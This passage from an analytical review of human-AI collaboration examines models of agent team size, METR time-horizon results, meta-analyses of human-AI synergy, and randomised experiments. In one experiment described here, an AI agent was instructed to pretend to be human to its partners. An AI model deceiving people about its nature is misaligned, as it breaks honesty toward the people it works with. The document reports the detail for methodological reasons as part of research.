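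The rule also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If so, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough test. In October, agents at OpenAI completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that predicts 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the actual figure was 35%. For March, the prediction is 5% and the actual figure was 13%. Researchers may have been more selective about which long tasks they delegated, so the comparison proves little by itself.

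Other evidence suggests that errors cluster, though. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evenly spaced checks would waste effort on the first group, so it would be better to find out early which kind of task the agent has been given.

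### Several people, each with agents

Liang then extends the model to n people who share a task, each with their own agents. The time to finish is

T = cE/n + βn + γτn

The first term is the human work, with c units per decision, split among n people. The second is the cost of keeping everyone's intentions consistent, which comes from the pairwise links behind Brooks's law. The third is the cost of fitting everyone's output together. It grows with τ, the rate at which a person with agents produces work compared with a person alone. Adding people shrinks the first term and raises the other two, so there is a best team size:

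n* = √(cE/(β + γτ))

Liang calculates this for a task of 5,000 decisions with four levels of agent. The last column of the table shows everyone's combined effort, calculated with Liang's formula.

| Output per person | Best team size | Time to finish | Total human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 100 | 100 | 7,500 |
| 2 times | 60 | 84 | 3,700 |
| 5 times | 32 | 63 | 1,500 |
| 10 times | 18 | 55 | 740 |

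When agents make each person ten times as productive, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18. The finishing time falls by less than half, because so much of the remaining time goes on coordination. Total labour falls about tenfold, so a company that looked only at delivery dates would miss most of the benefit.

Liang calls this an "AI-era Brooks's Law" and stresses the burden of integrating faster output. In the worked example, however, most of the shrinkage occurs because the strongest agents leave only a tenth as much human work to divide. Even if integration took no effort, the best team size would fall to 32 people. Integration reduces it further, to 18.

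That part of the result depends on β and γ, which Liang chose for illustration and did not measure. The integration overhead could fall if agents became good at merging one another's work, which would make the best team larger. It could also be higher than Liang assumes when the parts of a job depend heavily on one another.

The result also depends on the project staying the same size. If better agents lead an organisation to take on bigger projects, the best team size grows again, with the square root of the project's size. With the strongest agents, the best team size would be 100 for a project 30 times as large. The model therefore predicts smaller teams for a given project, but not necessarily smaller organisations.

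### What would break the straight line

Liang acknowledges that the linear growth of human effort is "essentially bookkeeping". If each decision takes a fixed amount of effort on average, the total must be proportional to the number of decisions. The simulations can't test this, because the program adds up that same effort decision by decision. Liang also lists studies of developers as consistent with the model, but the findings cited are slowdowns, flat delivery rates and lower success on harder tasks. They don't show how human effort changes when a task doubles in size. A direct test would be to give people tasks of the same kind in several sizes and record the minutes they spend on instructions, checks and repairs.

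Whether the straight line is realistic therefore depends on the assumptions, and at least three things could bend it. The first is hierarchy, because a single instruction such as "follow the accounting rules we used last year" can settle hundreds of decisions. If longer tasks mostly repeat the same kinds of decision, the person may need to give few extra instructions. Liang replies that big tasks keep branching into new choices, so specification would still grow almost in proportion to size. This reply seems right for designing a product but wrong for converting 10,000 files to a new format.

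Learning during the task would have a larger effect. Suppose the agent learns from each answer, so that the chance of needing help is one in ten at the tenth decision and one in a hundred at the hundredth. A task of 1,000 decisions would then need about 7.5 instructions, and one of 2,000 only about 8.2. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but argues that agents in early 2026 did not learn in this sense, because they only added text to their context without updating their weights. A written note of the user's preferences might achieve much of the same effect without changing the weights.

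The third is automatic checking. In Liang's formula for this case, a task with 30% novelty needs 0.37 units of human effort per decision when a machine can check nothing and 0.08 when it can check everything. Most of that saving comes from the novel decisions, because the agent can keep trying until its work passes the tests. Yet Liang also says that knowing whether an answer is right does not reveal what the right answer is. These claims are consistent only if the tests already capture what the person wants, so someone still has to specify that by writing the tests.

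Even without automatic checks, people can sometimes review a random sample whose size doesn't grow with the output. If a reviewer checks 300 random items and finds no errors, the agent's error rate is unlikely to be 1% or more, since an agent with a rate that high would pass at most one time in 20. This holds whether the agent has produced ten thousand items or ten million. But sampling estimates the error rate without finding most of the errors. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would pass this test about one time in five and would leave 50,000 errors in ten million items. Sampling therefore suits work where a few errors are tolerable, such as tagging photographs, but not prescriptions.

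### Long runs and machine-checked proofs

Agents now complete some very long tasks. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (March 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra noted that agents had written a browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Citing METR's November update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

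These results are evidence against any fixed limit on how long an agent can go without correction, but they are less informative about specification and checking. METR explains that its time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long an expert would need, not how long an agent can run unattended. Its main tests use self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so people specified the work and built the checks before the agent started. In Liang's terms, the tasks are highly verifiable and leave few decisions about what the person wants. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic scores.

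The November update also included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and inside companies. By his estimate, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam addresses, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that everyday work still contains many decisions agents can't infer.

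In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI. We can't tell from this figure whether human effort grows linearly, because it doesn't show how many interventions each task needed or how long they took.

Mathematics comes closest to removing the need to inspect output. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, but the statement may take a few lines while the proof runs to thousands. The amount of human checking therefore depends on the length of the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof, so Liang's assumption about verification fails here, an exception Liang's paper allows for.

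The benefit covers only the parts of an argument that have been formalized. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A proof assistant would have rejected such a step. A person or another AI system has to read any argument that exists only in prose.

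Using an AI system for that reading does not automatically remove the need for people. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that someone must verify the checker's work too, and that the chain of verification has to end with a person because only a person can be accountable. That person need not read everything. They could test the checker on planted errors and examine a sample of its verdicts, which would take much less time than reviewing the original work. The reviewer condition also applies to the checker, so a second agent improves on the first only if its own q/f is high enough, and it may miss the same errors as the first.

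Evidence from AI companies does not yet show how tightly human judgement limits progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR put progress on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times its earlier rate and judged that AI probably explained most of the increase, according to The Rundown AI. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 1.9 implies only that the part AI did not accelerate was at most 53% of the original work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

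A worse reason human effort can stop growing is that people stop checking the agents' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling while the cost of verifying it rises as tasks get longer and expertise gets scarcer, so firms have an incentive to deploy output that nobody has verified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a software team's capacity to review code does not grow when its agents produce more of it. The amount of code that people approve does not show how carefully they read it or whether their review changed any decision. Human minutes per task could therefore fall because the agent no longer needs checking, or only because nobody has time to check it.

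## Pooled experiments: do human-AI teams beat their best member?

The result of any single experiment on a human-AI team may be due to an unusual task or a weak AI model. Researchers therefore pool many experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) was the first large meta-analysis to compare teams with their better member. It covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tried several versions of the AI or scored the work in several ways.

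The teams did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 and worse than their better member by 0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be a gain of about 13 points and a loss of about 5. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.07 to 0.39, so the average loss could be slight or fairly large, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Who was better to begin with

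When people alone outperformed the AI alone, teams beat both, with a synergy of 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, teams did worse than the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.54.

One study shows both outcomes. Its participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified photographs of birds, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and teams 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and teams 90%, which was better than either member. Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the reviewer condition required a q/f ratio above 2.7 for both, and people achieved this only on the birds.

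Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who outperform the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. The people judging reviews may also have had almost nothing to contribute, since guessing on a yes-or-no question scores 50%.

Teams also did worse on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, than on creation tasks such as writing text or making images. Synergy averaged −0.27 on decisions and 0.19 on creation. The creation average comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine filling-in that AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made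 the whole decision, and the person chose the final answer. Only three experiments gave the two members separate sub-tasks in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether these teams did better or worse than their best member.

A small part of the average loss may come from using measured scores to pick the best member. Suppose a person and an AI are both truly 70% accurate, but each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two scores will average about 71.7%, so a team that is also 70% accurate will seem to have lost 1.7 points. This can't explain the large losses where the AI was far ahead, because there was little doubt about which member was better.

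### Generative AI and the 2026 update

Most of those experiments used older AI systems that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. As of 26 October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found augmentation of 0.53. Synergy averaged −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18) across the 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, that had an AI-alone result. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20. The loss has persisted with generative AI, but the intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap widely, so the figures don't show that teams have got worse.

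Teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This makes sense, because members who do different parts don't have to decide whose answer is right. But researchers may have divided the labour mainly in tasks that are easy to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues also examined many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so a few could look important by chance. They treat these findings as hypotheses for new experiments.

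Explanations from the AI were associated with higher augmentation in the 2026 data, but had made no clear difference in 2024. The explanations may simply have led people to accept more answers from an AI that was usually right.

Results vary widely around these averages. In both analyses, over 90% of the variation between results reflects something other than sampling error. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), for example, people who managed stock with a language model's advice scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the person and the model working separately. Everyone, including the model, also had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm. The experiment used only three versions of the task, so the gain may not carry over to other inventory settings.

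Reviews of a single field have less evidence to draw on. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies and could pool only two on accuracy. Clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 health-care studies and found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

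### A review carried out by AI agents

AI agents did nearly all the work of AutoAnalysis. Vaccaro and colleagues registered the rules in advance and assembled 1,759 records in June 2026 from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then looked up every article that cited, or was cited by, an included paper. It repeated this for newly included papers, and the pool grew to 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra searched for a readable copy of each, read it, and kept 420 papers, from which it extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes.

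The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test. They also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audit random samples of 30, because a model from another family might not make the same mistakes as the first models. Claude's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size.

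The agreement rates are less reassuring than they look because the agents had rejected about 84% of the abstracts and 83% of the papers that reached full-text review. If the audited samples had the same mix, an auditor that rejected everything would have agreed with the agents at those same rates. The audit of extracted numbers found no errors, which is better evidence, but if one paper in ten contained an error, a sample of 30 would still contain none about 4% of the time. A stronger reason to trust the overall pattern is that the researchers also found it in 2024, when they did the work by hand on different studies.

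### Could people learn when to trust the AI?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers behind it. In the typical study, a participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Participants got this feedback in only ten of the 74 papers. Without it, people can't learn that the AI is reliable on, say, short reviews but not on long ones.

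The re-analysis compared synergy with and without feedback, first in all the studies and then only where the AI explained its answers.

| Experiments | Synergy | 95% credible interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 98 |
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 272 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| AI explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

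A credible interval is the range that, according to the statistical model, has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Only the estimate in the last row clearly differs from zero. The evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with a loss is therefore much stronger than the evidence that explanations with feedback bring synergy. Among experiments where the AI gave explanations, feedback made an estimated difference of 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference where the AI gave no explanations.

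The 24 effect sizes with both feedback and explanations come from at most four studies. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so studies that offer it may differ in other ways, such as how good people are at the task. Berger and colleagues added the 2024 analysis's other factors to their model one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but this can't rule out factors that nobody recorded. In three studies with data on every answer, they also found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

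Experiments without feedback can be unfair to people whose jobs provide it quickly, such as weather forecasters, who know by the next day whether it rained. But these experiments resemble a lawyer's work fairly well, because a lawyer who accepts an agent's doubtful clause may not find out for years that it was a mistake.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object that many experiments don't give participants enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions.

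Suppose an AI gives the right forecast for 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the prediction is right 80% of the time. If only one in 20 is late, it is right 17% of the time, and a traveller who wants the more likely answer should ignore it. Participants who don't know how common delays are can't tell which of these rates applies. Researchers who then conclude that participants trusted the AI too much or too little are judging them by information they didn't have.

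This objection weakens claims about bias more than it weakens the pooled averages. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether AI changed people's accuracy, even if the task was badly described. If a team scored lower than the AI, the loss is real, but the instructions may have caused it rather than people's judgement. When a task is fully described, researchers can check four possible causes of the loss: people may start with a wrong idea of how common each outcome is, misread what is on the screen, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose badly given what they believe.

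### Combining answers without any interaction

Removing the interaction is another way to find the source of the loss. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made on 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. No physician saw a model's answer, and a program combined the physicians' and models' diagnoses afterwards.

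The program gives a diagnosis one point when a physician or model ranks it first, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. It then multiplies those points by a weight based on how accurate that physician or model has been on other cases. If a physician ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and an equally weighted model ranks the clot first and pneumonia third, the clot wins by 1.5 points to 1.33.

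A physician combined with a model did better than either alone, and mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis, so the points for wrong diagnoses were spread over many possibilities while those for the correct one added up.

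Physicians and models had complementary knowledge here, and a simple rule could use it. The program also had an advantage over most experimental participants because it had learned from cases with known answers how much to trust each source. But the comparison with the meta-analyses is indirect, because the tasks and the AI systems differ. Zöller and colleagues also simulated the groups from written cases that editors may have picked for their teaching value, so the gain in a clinic could be smaller.

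*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people AI advice with a simulated alternative on the same tasks. In the alternative, a person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The comparison used ten datasets in which people had decided both with and without AI advice, with over 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. In all ten, the alternative was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

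Almost all of the difference comes from disagreements, which made up about a third of cases. The next table uses the paper's averages to estimate how many disagreements each method would settle correctly per 100 cases.

| Method | AI was right | Person was right | Total settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| Person decides after seeing advice | 7 | 10 | 17 or 18 |
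| Second person breaks the tie | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched only 34% of the time, and so missed 14 correct answers in every 100 cases. This accounts for the team's shortfall against the AI. Having a second person break ties only brings the team level with the AI, on these averages. A perfect chooser would get 13 more cases right.

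The comparison also favours the tie-break, which needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from that extra opinion rather than from independence. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of human time.

The tie-break procedure amounts to a majority vote between two people and the AI, so it overturns the AI only when both people disagree with it. Suppose that each person is right with probability h on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The accuracy formula in *Beyond AI advice* then implies that the vote beats the AI alone only if

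(h/(1 − h))² > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the same as in the reviewer condition. Two people who are each right 70% of the time can improve on an AI only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. If they are each right 80% of the time, the limit is about 94%. In practice the limits are probably lower, because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person chose the right answer only 47% of the time.

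Removing the interaction therefore doesn't help when people know too little. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and the tie-break procedure did worse than some forms of explained AI advice. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from a tournament to forecast how new ventures would perform. Combining the best human's forecasts with the best language model's did not improve on that model alone, and neither did any other human-model pairing.

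Together, these results indicate that much of the measured loss comes from the interaction, but only on tasks where people know something that the AI doesn't. The physicians, for example, often named diagnoses that the models had missed. Where the AI knows nearly everything the person knows, a better way of working together can at most stop the person from making the result worse.

### Advice on short tasks, mostly from older models

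In almost all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice rather than acting. According to the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, the AI suggested a single answer in 283 of the 370 effect sizes and several answers in 85. In the other two, it carried out its own solution unless the person vetoed it. Every experiment took place in a laboratory or online, and none asked people to handle several tasks at once. The 2024 average therefore mostly measures one kind of process loss, the failure to recognise whose answer is right. It includes little of the time people spend waiting for agents, briefing them and merging their work over a whole day.

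The evidence also lags behind current models. AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the AI systems in its experiments are generally older than the ones that did the review. Every model that Zöller and colleagues tested was over a year old when their paper appeared in June 2025. If newer models outperform people on more kinds of decision, more teams will probably do worse than the AI alone, as they did in the 2024 data wherever the AI was stronger. The effect on longer work is harder to predict, because agents can take over whole parts of a job, and dividing the labour was associated with better results in the 2026 data.

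## Randomised experiments with an AI teammate

In most of the pooled experiments, an AI gave advice and a person decided what to do with it. Other experiments give the AI a share of the work, such as writing an advertisement or carrying dishes in a computer game. Researchers assign partners or working methods at random, so the people in each condition are alike on average. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the partner or the method is the likely cause.

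### An agent in place of a colleague

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another participant or an AI agent on Pairit, their platform for live experiments. Each team had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report, each with a headline, two short texts and an image. Prizes depended on both the number and the quality of the ads. The experiment took place in October 2024, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, a current model at the time. The agent saw the same workspace as its partner and could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but it could not submit an ad. The teams submitted 11,024 ads.

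People working with an agent each submitted 50% more ads than people working with a human partner. But a person with an agent submitted 24% fewer ads than a human pair, averaging 5.8 compared with 7.6. The agent would have had to double output per person to fully replace the second person.

How much the agent contributed depends on how many ads a person would have made alone, which Ju and Aral acknowledge they did not test. If a person alone would have made 3.8 ads, half of a human pair's output, the agent added two, about half of what a second person would add. If a person alone would have made 5.8, the agent added nothing, and its partners look productive only because the human pairs reached 66% of their potential. A loss of that size is quite possible. Latané and colleagues measured the same 66% in pairs of shouting students, and the people making ads shared a workspace that held one ad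 at a time. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, whereas the agent took no part in submitting.

Ju and Aral call the agent a partial substitute for a human collaborator because other studies have found that AI makes individuals more productive. They are probably right, but those studies used different tasks, so they can't show how much a person working alone would have produced in this experiment. The experiment also had no agent-alone arm, so it can't test for synergy.

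The analysis also leaves out 83 sessions in which a human partner dropped out, 14% of all human pairs. Excluding them gives a fairer picture of how people work together when both are present, but it omits a coordination loss that agents mostly avoid. People assigned to a human partner also had to wait until one was free, while those assigned to an agent waited at most five seconds.

### Better text, worse images

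A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. The human-agent teams' text scored 0.32 points higher than the human pairs' text, but their images scored 0.14 points lower. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on either kind of ad.

The human-agent teams' text was also more uniform, which is unsurprising because the same model helped write it in all 1,258 teams. Average ratings don't reflect this lack of variety, which is a drawback for a company that wants to try out twenty different ads.

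Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of ad did about equally well on click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The estimated click rate was 1% lower for ads from human-agent teams, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% lower to 4% higher, so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

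The differences in quality may have been too small to matter much. That explanation fits Ju and Aral's estimates and is simpler than their own, which is that better text and worse images cancelled each other out. An extra point of text quality went with a 3.5% higher click rate, so a third of a point would go with a rate about 1% higher. Image quality had no measurable effect on click rates. Higher image quality may have lowered the cost per click, but only by 18 cents per point, against an average of $7.53, and that result could be due to chance.

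The ads were therefore about equally effective. A human pair made more ads in 40 minutes, but a person with an agent made more per hour of human work. An employer with a deadline might prefer the human pair, while one with a small payroll might prefer the person with an agent.

### More messages and fewer edits

People with an agent sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner (about 35 each compared with 22) and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves, shifting from writing towards directing. If the published total of 182,607 messages includes those from the agents, each agent sent about 90 messages in 40 minutes, which its partner had to read or ignore.

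The agent's instructions probably caused much of this communication overhead. Ju and Aral told it to explain each action in advance, ask its partner to confirm, and keep the partner engaged with questions and suggestions. This comes close to an approval gate, where an agent's action takes effect only after a named person accepts it. An agent with freer instructions might have needed far fewer messages, so the 56% should not be taken as the overhead of working with agents in general.

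Messages that built rapport or expressed feelings made up about 57% of what people sent to a human partner and 47% of what they sent to an agent. Ju and Aral think people may have focused more on the task because an agent needs no social attention. But people with agents sent so many more messages overall that, on these averages, they sent slightly more personal ones too, about 16 compared with 13. Most of the extra messages were about the task. The categories are also loose. A language model labelled each message separately and counted attitudes towards the task as emotional, so "love it" may count as personal.

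The figures on delegation need similar care. The agent wrote 58% of the text in its team, which Ju and Aral describe as 17% more delegation than in human pairs. The figure for human pairs is 50%, which is almost inevitable because the two members' shares add up to 100% and so average 50%. The software also credited the agent with any insertion of more than ten characters at once, which would include text that a person pasted in.

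Ju and Aral also conclude that talk about the task makes human-agent teams more productive, while personal talk makes human pairs more productive. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. When the share of task messages was ten percentage points higher, people in human pairs submitted about 0.4 fewer ads each, while people with an agent submitted about 0.05 more, a negligible difference. Text quality rose slightly with task talk in the human-agent teams. But the experiment didn't assign people to talk in a particular way, so pairs who got on well may simply have been better pairs.

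The experiment did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the agent had instructions to pretend to be human. Even so, 94.5% of its partners suspected that they were working with an AI or were unsure. Among people with a human partner, 43% also suspected an AI or were unsure. Some people in the human pairs may therefore have treated each other somewhat as they would treat an AI, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they would in an office.

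### A second person when AI is already there

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested both replacing a colleague with AI and adding AI to a human team at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods. In the 2024 experiment, 791 of the company's professionals spent a day in an online workshop developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Half of each group had a chat tool based on GPT-4. Experts graded the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

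The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI.

| Condition | Quality | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 381 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 412 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 886 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 925 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A second person added 0.24 without AI but only 0.02 with it. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about −0.20 to 0.24 for the with-AI estimate, so a second person may have added nothing or as much as without AI. Adjusting for the participants' backgrounds raises that estimate to 0.09.

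If the benefits of a colleague and of AI had added up, pairs with AI would have scored 0.62. They scored 0.23 less than that, though the shortfall could be due to chance. One plausible reason is that the colleague and the AI provided some of the same help. Among people working alone without AI, research specialists tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a similar mix. Procter & Gamble forms such pairs partly to combine the two kinds of knowledge, and people with AI could get some of the kind they lacked from the AI.

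The comparison also favours the pairs, because they used twice as much human time. A fairer test would compare them with the nominal groups used in brainstorming research, in which two people work separately and the company keeps the better proposal. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread that the published figures imply, the better of two proposals from people with their own AI would average about 0.85, compared with 0.39 for a pair sharing one. Without AI, the better of two would average about 0.56, compared with 0.24 for a pair. These estimates hold only if the company can always recognise the better proposal. Some of the spread also comes from disagreement among the graders rather than differences in quality, so the true advantage of separate work is smaller, though it could still be substantial.

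The experiment also shows that choosing the best idea is hard. Each person or pair first listed five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time and pairs with AI about 37%, compared with 20% for random choice. The ideas picked with AI were still better on average, because all five tended to be better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps with producing ideas and that human judgement remains valuable for selecting them. The figures fit that view, but people also seem to judge ideas less well when an AI has helped to write them.

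The graders worked without a time limit, so the scores don't account for the extra time needed to read proposals that were more than twice as long. The people with AI had received an hour of training in how to use it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool. Nobody ran GPT-4 alone on the same problems, so the experiment can't test for synergy.

People with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy during the task than people without it, whether they worked alone or in pairs. This boost might reduce motivation loss. However, the participants had signed up for a programme on using AI at work, so some of those who didn't get to use it may have been disappointed.

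### Telling pairs how to use the AI

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested a prescribed procedure for using AI on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The employees worked in 194 pairs, all with access to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in its part of the company.

Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through aloud, and then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. The aim was to make both people contribute before the AI wrote anything.

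The protocol seems to have lowered performance considerably. Pairs who followed their own methods averaged 15.6 out of 22, while pairs assigned to the protocol averaged 10.7. Those averages cover only finished plans, and 27% of the protocol pairs produced none, compared with 4% of the others. If a missing plan counts as zero, the averages are 15.0 and 7.8. Yet both groups rated their experience of the task about the same.

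Many pairs never managed to carry out the protocol. Farach and colleagues used the survey answers to sort pairs that had finished a plan.

| What the pair did | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of method | 84 | 17.2 |
| Protocol: met and used Copilot together | 22 | 12.5 |
| Protocol: could not meet | 23 | 12.3 |
| Protocol: met but used Copilot separately | 17 | 9.8 |

The pairs who followed the instructions scored no better than the pairs who couldn't meet at all. This is some evidence that technical trouble with meetings doesn't explain the whole loss, but it isn't conclusive, because the pairs sorted themselves into these groups and may have differed in other ways.

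Farach and colleagues describe the value of such a protocol as B − C, where B is the benefit of combining what people know and C is the overhead of coordinating them. B was probably small at Gap because the researchers had mostly paired people from the same part of the company and at the same level. C was large for a half-hour task. Copilot also had no information about the organisation beyond what the pair said aloud. A protocol might do better with partners who know different things, such as the research and commercial specialists at Procter & Gamble.

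The experiment has a serious weakness, because all the free-choice pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon. The gap in their scores is 0.81 standard deviations. Tiredness alone is unlikely to explain it, since time of day changes mental performance by at most 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in research that Farach and colleagues cite. But a network problem that afternoon could have lowered scores and stopped people from meeting. An AI model graded the plans and favoured longer ones. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3, but this may remove too much, since a pair that loses time to meetings will also write less.

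In the same afternoon session, employees learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" before each wrote a document alone. They scored 18.1 out of 20, while the morning group, who had ordinary Copilot training, scored 17.3. The difference could be due to chance, and over half of the afternoon group submitted nothing. All of the researchers work for Microsoft, but both groups used Copilot, so the researchers had no obvious reason to prefer either result.

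### An AI that moves too fast

Some coordination losses come from timing alone. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez measured one in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, using the game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many bowls of onion soup as they can. The AI player was a program trained by playing with copies of itself, not a language model. In the first study, 91 people played with it at its native speed of one action per frame. In the second, 85 people played with the same program slowed to the pace of human players. The researchers also recorded 62 pairs of people, as well as pairs of AI players.

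This design applies the demanding standard that Emami and colleagues describe, in which a mixed team has to beat both two people and two agents. In Roessling and colleagues' first study, run at native speed, the mixed team made 13% as many deliveries as the better of the two unmixed teams. In their second study, run at human speed, it made 75% as many. The mixed team made fewer deliveries than two people did in both studies.

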